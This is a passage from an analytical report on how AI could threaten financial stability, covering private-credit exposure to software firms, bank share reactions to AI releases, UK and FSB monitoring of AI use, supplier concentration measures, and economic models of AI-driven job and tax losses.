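Private credit is heavily exposed because private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, have bought many software companies. About a third of US private credit loans in recent years went to software, according to remarks by Tony Yoseloff, investment chief of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, reported by the Chinese news service 智通财经 (2026) in *“AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力!*. He also blamed high interest rates and inflated valuations, and pointed to the large amount of debt due in 2027 and 2028.

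Those dates matter because a company can default on a loan even if it has never missed an interest payment. Suppose a software company makes a profit of $100 million a year and owes $600 million at 10% interest. If competition from AI cuts its profit to $70 million, it can still pay the $60 million of annual interest. But when the loan falls due, new lenders may offer only four times its profit, or $280 million. Its owners must then find the other $320 million, or the company will default.

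Private credit defaults are rising, but the figures don't isolate the effect of AI. *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026) reported in August that defaults at four large managers were the worst since 2021. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) cites a count by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, in which defaults across the market nearly doubled in the third quarter. Most of these borrowers had broken a loan condition rather than missed a payment, so the count may give early warning. But healthcare companies fared worst, which suggests that AI is not the main cause.

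Other figures can make lending look healthier than it is. Lenders often postpone a default by extending a troubled loan or letting the borrower add unpaid interest to the debt. A survey in Randall (2026), *Private credit demand holds firm, but investors are growing cautious*, found that investors were still keen on private credit in the autumn, though more cautious than before. Meanwhile, Vukelj (2026), *Private Credit*, reported that loans to software companies owned by private equity were declining. Companies with debts due in 2027 may therefore struggle to refinance them even if private credit as a whole keeps growing.

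Some funds could also face a run. Several US funds that sell to wealthy individuals received so many withdrawal requests in 2026 that they limited payments, typically to 5% of the fund each quarter. The limit prevents a fire sale, but it gives investors a reason to ask early and for more than they need. If requests reach 10% of a fund with a 5% limit, investors get half of what they request, so someone who wants $50,000 would have to request $100,000. Economists Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng see run-like conditions in such funds, whose loans are hard to sell and whose bank borrowing is expensive (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory*, 2026). The Bank of England considers these funds a fairly small group but warns that their troubles could spread to other lenders.

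Data-centre loans suffer if AI disappoints and software loans suffer if it succeeds, but cheap AI could damage both, so a lender can't rely on one to offset the other. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports an ECB warning that cheaper models could undercut AI companies' earnings. The same models would make it easier for customers to replace the software they buy. Kerbl similarly argues that AI could benefit society greatly but earn investors poor returns if competitors can easily copy it.

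### What bank shares reveal

If investors expect AI to harm banks, bank shares should fall on news of AI progress. Kerbl tested this using the daily share prices of 75 US and 54 European banks from 2018 to the winter of 2024–25.

His first test used Nvidia's share price as a measure of AI progress. He estimated how each bank's shares moved with Nvidia's after allowing for the general market, differences between types of company, and bitcoin, which people mined with Nvidia's chips. When Nvidia rose 10%, European bank shares rose an extra 0.2% on average. The effect was larger for big banks, and the results imply a negative effect for European banks with less than about €35 billion of assets.

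He found no statistically significant effect for US banks. The estimate's margin of error implies that a 10% rise in Nvidia's share price moves US bank shares by between −0.09% and +0.05%, so a large reaction in ordinary conditions is unlikely.

For the second test, a small panel of experts chose four surprising advances: the releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and the preview of OpenAI's o1. Kerbl used the three months before each event to predict how groups of bank shares would normally move with the market, then compared their actual movements with the prediction over the 15 trading days after the event. When he combined the events, he again found no significant effect on US banks. Smaller European banks did worse than predicted after all four events, and the combined result was statistically significant at several points between eight and 14 days later. For large European banks,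 the fall was significant only on the eighth day.

The result for small European banks is fragile. If rises and falls were equally likely, four falls in a row would happen by chance one time in 16. Only the release of GPT-4 had a significant effect by itself. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank closed and five days before the emergency sale of Credit Suisse, when investors had strong reasons unrelated to AI to sell bank shares.

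Because the first test uses Nvidia's share price, it can register a major AI advance as a setback. The experts counted DeepSeek-R1 as a breakthrough, but Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips.

Both tests can detect whether investors expect AI to raise or lower a typical bank's profits relative to the market, but they are much less suited to detecting systemic risk. Kerbl controlled for the general market, which removed any loss that banks share with everyone else. An AI crash would do much of its damage through these shared losses. A share price also averages over good and bad outcomes. If AI adds a 1% chance that a bank loses half its value but also cuts costs enough to raise that value by 0.5%, the price stays the same. Kerbl's data also end before most of the borrowing began.

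### An ordinary boom or a systemic risk?

Many investment booms end in heavy losses without a banking crisis. When the dotcom bubble burst, shareholders bore most of the losses, and the US recession of 2001 was mild. According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the ECB likens the AI boom to that bubble and says a wave of large share listings could be a sign of late-stage exuberance.

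*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, concludes that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", as long as AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and excellent credit ratings. They also fund some of their AI investment by selling shares, which creates no debt to repay. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026.

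The opposing view is that debt has made this boom different. The ECB warns that a change in investor sentiment could now spread losses beyond the share market. Borrowing may also grow quickly, since the average forecast for hyperscalers' investment in 2028 rose from under $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion in July 2026. The hyperscalers' strong credit ratings give reassurance about their bonds, but less about guarantees that might all fall due in the same year.

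The damage a loss does depends on who bears it. A pension fund with $200 billion of assets and no debts can lose $10 billion and pay somewhat lower pensions. The same loss would make a bank with $200 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital insolvent. Kerbl therefore wants financial authorities to find out whether resilient investors or weak ones are funding the boom. The $4 trillion estimate doesn't show this, because it adds up what hyperscalers have promised rather than what each creditor would lose.

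An authority would need to trace shares, bonds and loans through investment funds to their final owners. If a Spanish household owns a Luxembourg fund that holds American bonds, a simple count by country lists the bonds as held by Luxembourg rather than Spain. The authority would also need to know how much banks have lent to private credit funds, and how much of an AI company's revenue comes from firms that it or its suppliers finance.

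The contracts behind the data centres matter as much as the holdings. A supervisor could start with the ten data-centre financing vehicles that owe the most to local banks, insurers and pension funds, and find out who must pay if each vehicle's tenant leaves. If two hyperscalers have guaranteed the rent on all ten, the country's statistics will record two large exposures as ten smaller ones.

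## Surveys, supervisory data and indicators of AI use

Authorities have to ask banks which AI models they use to approve loans and which cloud companies' computers run them, because share and bond prices do not reveal this. Most authorities have only begun to ask. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority of those that answered an international survey in early 2025 collected some data on AI in finance. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often. The survey received 28 replies from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

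### How authorities find out who uses what

Most authorities rely on surveys of financial firms. These are usually voluntary, so the firms that reply may differ from those that don't. Suppose 60% of a country's banks use AI, and 40% of users answer the survey but only 20% of non-users do. Out of every 100 banks, 24 users and eight non-users reply, so the survey estimate of adoption is 75%.

Supervisory returns avoid this bias where the law requires firms to complete them. Over a third of the supervisors who replied to the Financial Stability Board collected some reporting on AI, though typically ad hoc. A supervisor can also match the returns with each bank's accounts to learn what share of the country's deposits banks that depend on the same model hold.

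A register of supplier contracts is the quickest way to find a supplier that many firms share. EU law has required financial firms to keep one for their technology contracts since January 2025. But registers work less well for AI than for cloud services. A bank that buys a fraud-detection program may not know that it runs another company's language model, and a bank that downloads a free model may have no contract to list.

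Incident reports show which dependencies have already caused trouble. If one cloud outage stops 60 banks, the authority may receive 60 reports, so it needs to count events and affected firms separately. Many authorities collect reports of cyber incidents but struggle to identify the ones that involve AI.

AI companies hold the most detailed evidence, because they can observe how their customers use a model from hour to hour. In Anthropic's published index of activity on its Claude chatbot, automation rose from 27% of task-oriented conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This suggests that people were handing over more whole tasks, but the figures cover one company's product and do not identify banks. A financial authority would learn more from the number of local banks and funds using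 each version of a model, and from how sharply their requests rise on a day of market panic, but authorities' surveys generally leave AI companies out.

### What British firms reported in 2026

Britain has one of the most detailed public records of AI use in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the results of their fourth survey in October 2026, in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). The survey received replies from 196 firms, 105 of which completed a longer version with detailed questions about AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

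Participation was voluntary, and *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) encouraged all firms to take part. The survey had no fixed sample, so it has no meaningful response rate, and the 196 firms are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands that the FCA regulates. The Bank's separate Systemic Risk Survey, which measures confidence in the financial system, had 57 participants and a 66% response rate in early 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

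The table compares the AI survey with the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 2026 figures come from DIGIT and from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Each firm judges for itself which systems are "highly material", based on how much they matter to its decisions, customers and finances.

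| Result | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems that firms rate highly material | 16% | 7% |
| AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn that the two editions differ in scope and in who replied, so small changes between them mean little. But the growth in the number of systems is too large to dismiss. The number of highly material systems rose while their share of the total fell to 7%, so the total more than doubled, while the number of firms replying rose by only 66%.

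Firms have also turned to suppliers for their most important systems. In 2024 they rated about 16% of bought systems highly material, and about the same share of those built in-house. The 2026 percentages imply shares of about 9.5% for bought systems and 5.4% for in-house ones. Yet only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

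The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, so they have a large effect on these results. If half of their systems came from suppliers, for example, the share at all other firms would have to be about 31% to produce the overall figure of 39%. The overall figure would then fall to about 31% if the ten firms skipped the next survey, even if no firm had changed supplier.

Among the firms that completed the longer version, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly for coding and office work. Some 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to use them within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

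The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. Even if these firms were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 7%. The number of firms also matters less than the money their agents control, which the survey did not measure. In the 2024 edition, 2% of AI systems had "fully autonomous decision-making", but that is a share of systems, not firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

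In the same survey, about 57% of firms rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be so within one to three years. For dependence on critical suppliers, the figures were 40% and 63%. Firms have a closer view of their own systems than any regulator, but they follow the same news as everyone else, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

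The answers will also go out of date quickly. Firms had until 31 July 2026 to reply, and recent editions of the survey have appeared every two years. If the next one comes out in October 2028, the best public figures on AI in British finance will be 27 months old by then.

### The Financial Stability Board's menu of indicators

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence of it. An inventory of the AI systems that banks use is a direct indicator of adoption. Patents, job advertisements and technology spending are proxies, which are easy to collect but can be misleading. Patent counts, for example, can miss adoption because a bank does not need a patent to use a model it has bought. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of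 their applications levelled off in the last three, as language models were spreading through the industry.

Authorities have made the most progress on measuring supplier dependence. The Financial Stability Board's indicators include the share of AI applications from outside suppliers, the number of critical services each supplier supports, and the number of systemically important firms that depend on those services. A service is critical if its failure could seriously damage a firm's finances, vital operations or ability to meet legal duties.

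Most authorities that assess dependence on AI ask each firm to judge its own services, which can hide a shared weakness. Suppose 50 banks use the same AI tool to screen payments for fraud. Each may consider an outage tolerable because its customers could use another bank for a day. But if the tool fails at all 50 at once, it could leave customers with no other bank to use. Only an authority that combines the banks' answers can see this risk.

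The menu of indicators also includes the cost and time of switching suppliers, but the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities study either in depth. This gap matters in the British debate over dependence on foreign technology, where the trade body techUK argues that British finance does not need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. That argument is reasonable if a bank can move a critical service within hours, but much less so if the move takes a year.

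Market correlation is the hardest vulnerability to track. The Financial Stability Board lists no usable direct indicator, and although a measure of how firms' models affect one another might be a good one, none is available. The proxies are the number of firms that use each model or data source, the autonomy of the models, and statistical links between AI use and market movements. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages, like software updates, affect AI users at a known time, but researchers cannot infer from an outage on a calm day how those users would trade in a crisis.

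For cyber risk, an authority can count AI-related attacks on financial firms, internal mistakes such as staff pasting confidential data into a chatbot, and incidents at AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board also proposes registers of how firms use AI for defence. Without these registers, a rise in attacks may look alarming even if defences have improved faster.

For model risk, the indicators include AI's share of all the models a firm uses, the degree of automated decision-making, and the number of faults that supervisors find. The number of faults needs to be compared with the number of inspections. If supervisors find 30 faults in 100 inspections one year and 45 in 200 the next, the count rises by half but the rate per inspection falls by a quarter. The Financial Stability Board found it hard to identify specific indicators for misaligned AI, whose behaviour departs from the standards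 set by its developers or users.

One difficulty is that authorities and firms use different definitions. Suppose a bank has 100 AI models, of which it built 30, bought 30, and bought and adapted 40. Some firms class adapted models as internal and others as external, so the bank could report a supplier share of 30% or 70%. Data collection is also expensive, and many AI suppliers fall outside financial supervision. Members therefore suggested asking a few valuable questions regularly instead of many questions occasionally. One authority credited simple questions for the very high response to its voluntary survey.

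### Measuring concentration

A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and approaches 0 if there are many small ones. Suppose four companies supply all the AI services that a country's banks use, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30

This is also the probability that two purchases picked at random, in proportion to those shares, come from the same supplier. A market with 3.3 equal-sized suppliers would be just as concentrated.

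Now suppose that the two largest suppliers run their models on the same cloud, while the other two each use a different one. At cloud level, the first two shares merge:

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54

The country has four AI suppliers, but its cloud services are about as concentrated as they would be with 1.9 cloud providers of equal size. A failure of the largest AI supplier would stop 40% of services, while a failure of the shared cloud would stop 70%.

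The result also depends on which services the assessor counts. Suppose the banks use 100 AI services, of which 20 are critical. The smallest supplier overall provides ten of the critical ones, and the others provide five, three and two. The index for critical services is 0.35, only slightly above the 0.30 for all services. But the smallest supplier's failure would now do the most damage, because it provides half of the critical services. An authority should therefore keep the list of suppliers and what they support, as well as the index.

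Concentration matters less where a failure takes longer to cause harm. If all four suppliers used chips from one company, the index for chips would be 1. But if that company stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working. A cloud outage would affect the banks within minutes, whereas they would notice a halt in chip deliveries only as suppliers struggled to expand or make repairs.

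Surveys rarely provide the shares that this calculation needs. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the University of Cambridge research centre CCAF, found that 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. The figures add up to more than 100% because many firms use several providers. They do not show how much work each provider does, or whether a firm could move its work from one to another during an outage. The survey also found that the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry.

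A count of supplier relationships can understate dependence on a single supplier. Suppose 100 banks each name three cloud companies, and all of them run 90% of their AI on the same one. That company gets 100 of the 300 mentions, so its share appears to be 33%. For critical services, an authority would do better to ask banks, for each supplier, what proportion of the work would stop if that supplier failed.

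### Exposure outside the financial sector

Banks can lose money if AI damages the companies they lend to, even if the banks don't use AI themselves. In a special feature in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB introduced an indicator of companies' exposure to AI-related opportunities and risks. EconoTimes reports that a sizeable share of companies were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. Because the indicator covers opportunities as well as risks, an exposed company is not necessarily likely to default.

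A supervisor could match such an indicator with loan records, because the share of companies that are exposed matters less than how much they owe and to which banks. Suppose exposed companies owe €60 billion to a country's banks. If AI causes an extra 10% of those loans to default and the banks recover half of what they lent, they lose €3 billion. A banking system with €40 billion of capital could absorb that loss, but a single bank with €2 billion of capital that had made most of the loans would fail.

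General adoption figures are a cruder guide, because a company that occasionally uses a translation tool counts the same as one that has automated its call centre. Figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited by EconoTimes, show that about one in five EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points from 2024. Britain's economy-wide survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), also covers how often firms use AI, how many of their staff use it, what they spend on it and how they expect their workforce to change by 2030.

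The IMF's AI Preparedness Index compares 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. Its ranking closely follows income per head. Kerbl calculates a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At that correlation, predictions of a country's place in the index from its income rank alone would typically be off by about 23 places.

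The index therefore gives a finance ministry little information beyond how rich its country is. A rank far below what the country's income would predict is more informative, because it may point to weak infrastructure or skills that the government could improve. The index measures readiness to adopt AI and benefit from it, not safety. A well-prepared country may have more services that depend on AI and more savings invested in it.

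### Indicators a country could track

The Financial Stability Board's report leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy and energy use because their implications for financial stability remain unclear. A national assessment must include them, since job losses and falling tax revenue could weaken borrowers and the government at the same time. It also needs measures of AI capability, because data on past harm may be a poor guide to what a new model makes possible.

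The table combines some of the Financial Stability Board's indicators with others that cover these gaps. Statistical offices, tax authorities and central banks already hold much of the data on jobs, tax receipts and debt. The indicators on model versions and on agents' access to deposits would usually require new reporting.

| Indicator | What it measures | Source | Frequency | Route it warns about | How it can mislead |
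|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of critical services that depend on each AI model and cloud | How far one failure would spread | Contract registers and supervisory returns | Yearly, with notice of major changes | AI used inside finance | It misses models hidden inside other products |
| Time needed to switch AI supplier | Whether firms could replace a failed service | Timed trials by firms | Yearly | AI used inside finance | One firm's trial ignores the queue if every firm switches at once |
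| Number of firms using each model version to trade or manage cash | Potential for herding | Supervisory returns | Quarterly | AI used inside finance | Firms may give the same model different instructions |
| Uninsured deposits that agents can move without a person's approval | Potential speed of a bank run | Returns from banks | Quarterly | AI used inside finance | Banks cannot always tell an agent from a customer |
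| AI-related cyber incidents and number of firms affected | Attacks and their spread | Incident reports | As they occur | Attacks | Investigators often cannot identify the tools, and better detection raises the count |
| Time taken to repair critical software flaws | Speed of defence | Returns from banks and suppliers | Monthly | Attacks | An average can hide one vital system that nobody can repair |
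| AI-related debt and guarantees, by final owner | Who would lose if the boom ended | Securities and loan records | Quarterly | Investment | Fund holdings and complex contracts can hide the final owner |
| Loans to companies exposed to AI | Possible losses on lending | Loan records matched with an exposure indicator | Quarterly | Workers, firms and governments | Some exposed companies will gain from AI |
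| Employment and vacancies in occupations that AI can perform | Early job losses | Payroll records and job advertisements | Monthly | Workers, firms and governments | A recession can have the same effect |
| Income tax and payroll receipts compared with forecasts | Pressure on public finances | Tax authority | Monthly | Workers, firms and governments | Bonuses or tax changes can hide falling employment |
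| Success of new models in hacking and biological-weapons tests | What attackers may soon be able to do | Government AI security institutes | At each major release | Attacks and wider disaster | Tests may omit real defences or fail to draw out a model's full ability |
| Delay before freely downloadable models match restricted ones | Time left to strengthen defences | Repeated capability tests | Quarterly | Attacks and wider disaster | The delay may be short for simple tasks and long for hard ones |
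| Power and telecom systems that AI controls without human approval | How an AI failure could disable services that finance needs | Regulators of those industries | Yearly | Wider disaster | A manual override may exist only on paper |

An authority should decide in advance the level of an indicator at which it will act, and base that threshold on how the damage would spread. In the earlier example of six banks, payments began to fail once three banks shared the faulty program. The supervisor should therefore step in before a third bank adopts it, even if a national concentration index has barely changed.

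## Economic models of job loss, tax revenue and growth

Payroll data can show that jobs are disappearing, but a government also needs to know how much output, tax revenue and credit would disappear with them. To estimate this, economists often treat work as a collection of tasks and ask which ones AI will take over. Their results range from an imperceptible rise in productivity to a collapse in wages within about three years.

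Financial authorities need these projections because layoffs and business failures lead to loan defaults just as the government collects less tax and pays more in benefits. The government then has to borrow more, and investors may demand higher interest. Banks own many government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, so they can lose money on these bonds as well as on loans.

### A small estimate from two numbers

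One of the lowest estimates comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result that lets economists add up small improvements across an economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's work. He assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of all work. In the experiments he drew on, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving on the total cost is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He thinks this may be too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and his adjusted figure is 0.53%.

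The method is transparent, so a finance ministry can easily replace his numbers with its own. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved the same 14.4%, productivity would rise by 7.2% over the decade. If the saving also doubled to 28.8%, productivity would rise by 14.4%. But Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, and AI that affected half of all tasks would change prices, wages and industries.

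The formula also leaves out some of AI's possible effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, describes four ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu's estimate covers automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep, but omits improving the tasks machines already do and creating new ones. Kerbl adds that the estimate ignores scientific progress, which could raise productivity in every occupation. He also sees reasons to distrust the much larger forecasts from AI companies, whose leaders have to convince investors and whose own work, research and coding, suits AI unusually well.

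### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh examine what happens if automation extends beyond a small share of tasks in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can perform tasks that need more computation, while people remain essential for the rest.

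At first, automation raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and workers are still scarce in the tasks only people can do. But displaced workers then crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once they are as plentiful in those tasks as machines are in the others, some have to compete with machines directly, and wages fall to what a machine earns its owner. Investment in more machines delays this point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

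The table shows this race, using the model's equations and starting values. Output and wages begin at 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Stock of machines and other capital | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Starting level | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 82% | Unchanged | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 82% | Doubled | 222 | 103 | 30% |

In the second row, the country is almost a third richer, but wages have fallen by 64% even though people still do 18% of tasks. In the third row, investment has kept up and wages are slightly higher than at the start, but workers' share of income is less than half what it was.

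Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

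If the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, wages on the first path peak after about ten years and eventually collapse, even though automation is slow. Wages can keep growing in versions of the model where society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, or where AI speeds up innovation enough to raise the return on everything, including labour.

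The simulations have no banks or governments, and no unemployment, because every worker finds a job at the market wage. One representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even when wages collapse and would have no trouble repaying a mortgage. Real borrowers often own little except a home, so the same collapse in wages would be far more dangerous for lenders.

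### The assumption behind the gap

Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect about 5% of work within ten years, while in the AGI scenarios it eventually does all work. This difference accounts for most of the gap between their projections. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the Korinek and Suh scenarios, says the outcome depends on how hard the remaining tasks are to automate and how fast AI improves.

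Estimates between the two extremes mostly assume that AI will affect more tasks than Acemoglu does. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a BIS bulletin by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), compares several that put the gain at 0.3–0.9 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, a report by an expert panel for the G7 governments (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024), gives a range of 0.1–1.2 points. The panel also described three futures, one with gradual progress, one with AGI in 20 years and one with AGI in three to five years. These closely match Korinek and Suh's scenarios, but Korinek sat on the panel, so they are not independent support.

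Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the experiments on cost savings used language models from early 2023 or before. AI can now do many tasks that those models could not, including the expert-level hacking described earlier. His 5% ceiling on what AI can profitably do within a decade now looks too low, although firms may take years to reorganise around AI.

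National figures do not settle how much AI adds to productivity growth. US output per hour rose by about 2.2% in 2025, which The Next Web (2026) described as closer to a recovery from a weak patch than a step change. Productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so an extra 0.07 points from AI would be undetectable, and even an extra 0.5 points would take several years to detect.

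### The effect on jobs so far

In September 2026 Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve judged that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, Campbell reported. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones, and urged the country to prepare for serious short-term disruption.

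International data give more reason for concern. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. In countries that score high on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while it stayed flat in low-scoring countries.

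Both comparisons mix the effect of AI with other factors. The study of US sectors measures exposure by the share of data scientists in each sector's staff, so it picks out technology-heavy industries, many of which overhired during the pandemic and later cut back. The preparedness index closely follows national income, so the second comparison is largely between richer and poorer countries, which differed in many other ways after 2023.

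Aldasoro and colleagues also cite work by Kansal and Rungcharoenkitkul, who used a language model to analyse companies' earnings calls and found that nearly 80% of firms planned to automate more production and replace more labour. Executives have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors. Many firms are also still waiting to see whether the technology is worth reorganising for, so the plans are better evidence about the next few years than about the present.

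A modest effect of AI on jobs could easily go unnoticed. Suppose employers in a large country normally lay off 1.7 million people a month. If AI caused another 50,000 layoffs a month, the total would rise by only 3%, which is within the normal range of variation. Yet after a year, an additional 600,000 people would have lost their jobs. Firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. This mostly hurts young people looking for a first job, few of whom have mortgages, so banks might see no rise in defaults until firms began to dismiss older staff.

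In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr described three futures, ranging from adoption that wrecks the job market to a complete stall, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that he called one of them a "jobless boom". In such a boom, a finance ministry that watched only GDP would think the economy was doing well while its tax revenue weakened.

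### What happens to tax revenue

Most countries tax wages more heavily than profits and other income from capital. If AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue can fall even when the economy does not shrink. Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income, even though he estimates that it will have little effect on growth. Barr said in his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, that AI could also make workers more productive, with those on low and middle incomes gaining most. If this raised their wages enough, tax revenue would not fall.

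Suppose labour earns 60% of a country's GDP and the state takes 29% of it. Capital earns the other 40%, and the state takes half as much, 14.5%. If AI moves 5% of GDP from labour to capital, revenue changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour | 60 × 0.29 = 17.4% of GDP | 55 × 0.29 = 15.95% |
| Tax on capital | 40 × 0.145 = 5.8% | 45 × 0.145 = 6.525% |
| Total | 23.2% | 22.475% |

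The state loses about 0.7% of GDP a year. It could recover the money by raising the tax on capital from 14.5% to 16.1%, if owners did not move their profits abroad. Growth could also make up the loss, but GDP would have to be 3.2% higher than before. If AI raised GDP by 0.5% a year, that would take between six and seven years. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over a decade is far below the 3.2% needed.

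Benefits and interest add to the cost. If 2% of workers are out of work because of AI, and each receives half the average wage, the state pays another 0.6% of GDP. Suppose the country also has debt equal to its GDP, refinances an eighth of it each year, and faces interest rates one percentage point higher. The higher rates add 0.125% of GDP to its costs in the first year and 1% once it has refinanced all the debt. The total gap grows from about 1.4% of GDP to 2.3%, not counting interest on what the state borrows to cover it.

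Reuters reports that labour's share of US business output was a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 60–65% from the Second World War until early this century. At the tax rates in the example, a fall from 60% to 52.8% would reduce tax revenue by about 1% of GDP a year. Much of the fall came before modern AI, so AI cannot be the main cause, but the US would enter an AI transition with an already weakened tax base.

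Under the same tax rates, government revenue depends on how much investment accompanies automation and whether the state can tax the income from that investment. In the Korinek and Suh model, if automation rises from 61% to 82% of tasks and the capital stock stays the same, revenue falls by about 7% although output rises by 31%. If capital doubles, revenue rises by about 75%. A country could struggle to pay for existing services in the first case but afford generous support for displaced workers in the second.

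### Four scenarios for banks

Kerbl asks what banks should fear at different levels of AI progress, and his main danger changes from one scenario to the next.

With moderate AI, which he considers the present state, it is deception. Someone could fake a recording of a bank's distressed chief risk officer telling regulators about an unexpected loss. Posting it publicly would cause alarm, but sending it privately to a few large shareholders might be worse, because the bank and its supervisors would struggle to find out why the shares were falling.

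The main danger from powerful, fast-improving AI is that borrowers cannot repay their loans. When productivity rises, an industry can produce more, produce the same amount with fewer workers, or lose workers and capital to other industries. Hospitals could use AI to treat more patients, for example, but a potato chip maker cannot expect to sell many more chips. The faster AI improves, the less time workers have to change industries, and the more layoffs and business failures banks will face.

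In Kerbl's third scenario, AI matches or surpasses people. He thinks the problem of controlling such systems, and the rivalry between states that want them, would matter far more than financial stability. He also considers governing them outside the main job of financial authorities. In the fourth, AI fails commercially, which would hurt banks and households through falling share prices and unpaid debts, as described earlier. This fourth scenario can happen together with any of the others.

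Banks need to give the third scenario some attention themselves because their loans last so long. A bank that grants a 25-year mortgage in 2026 relies on the borrower's wages until 2051. In the slower of the two AGI simulations, wages collapse well before then. The bank does not need a view on when AGI will arrive, but its supervisor should know how much of the bank's lending depends on wages that far ahead.

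Kerbl's usual remedy, that banks hold more capital and cash, works well if the damage is temporary. After a burst of automation, a bank with enough capital could give borrowers more time until wages recover, though nine years is a long wait. If wages never recover, giving borrowers more time only postpones the loss, and a bank would do better to recognise it early. The right policy towards struggling borrowers therefore depends on whether wages will recover, which nobody may know when the first defaults occur.

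### Why countries would fare differently

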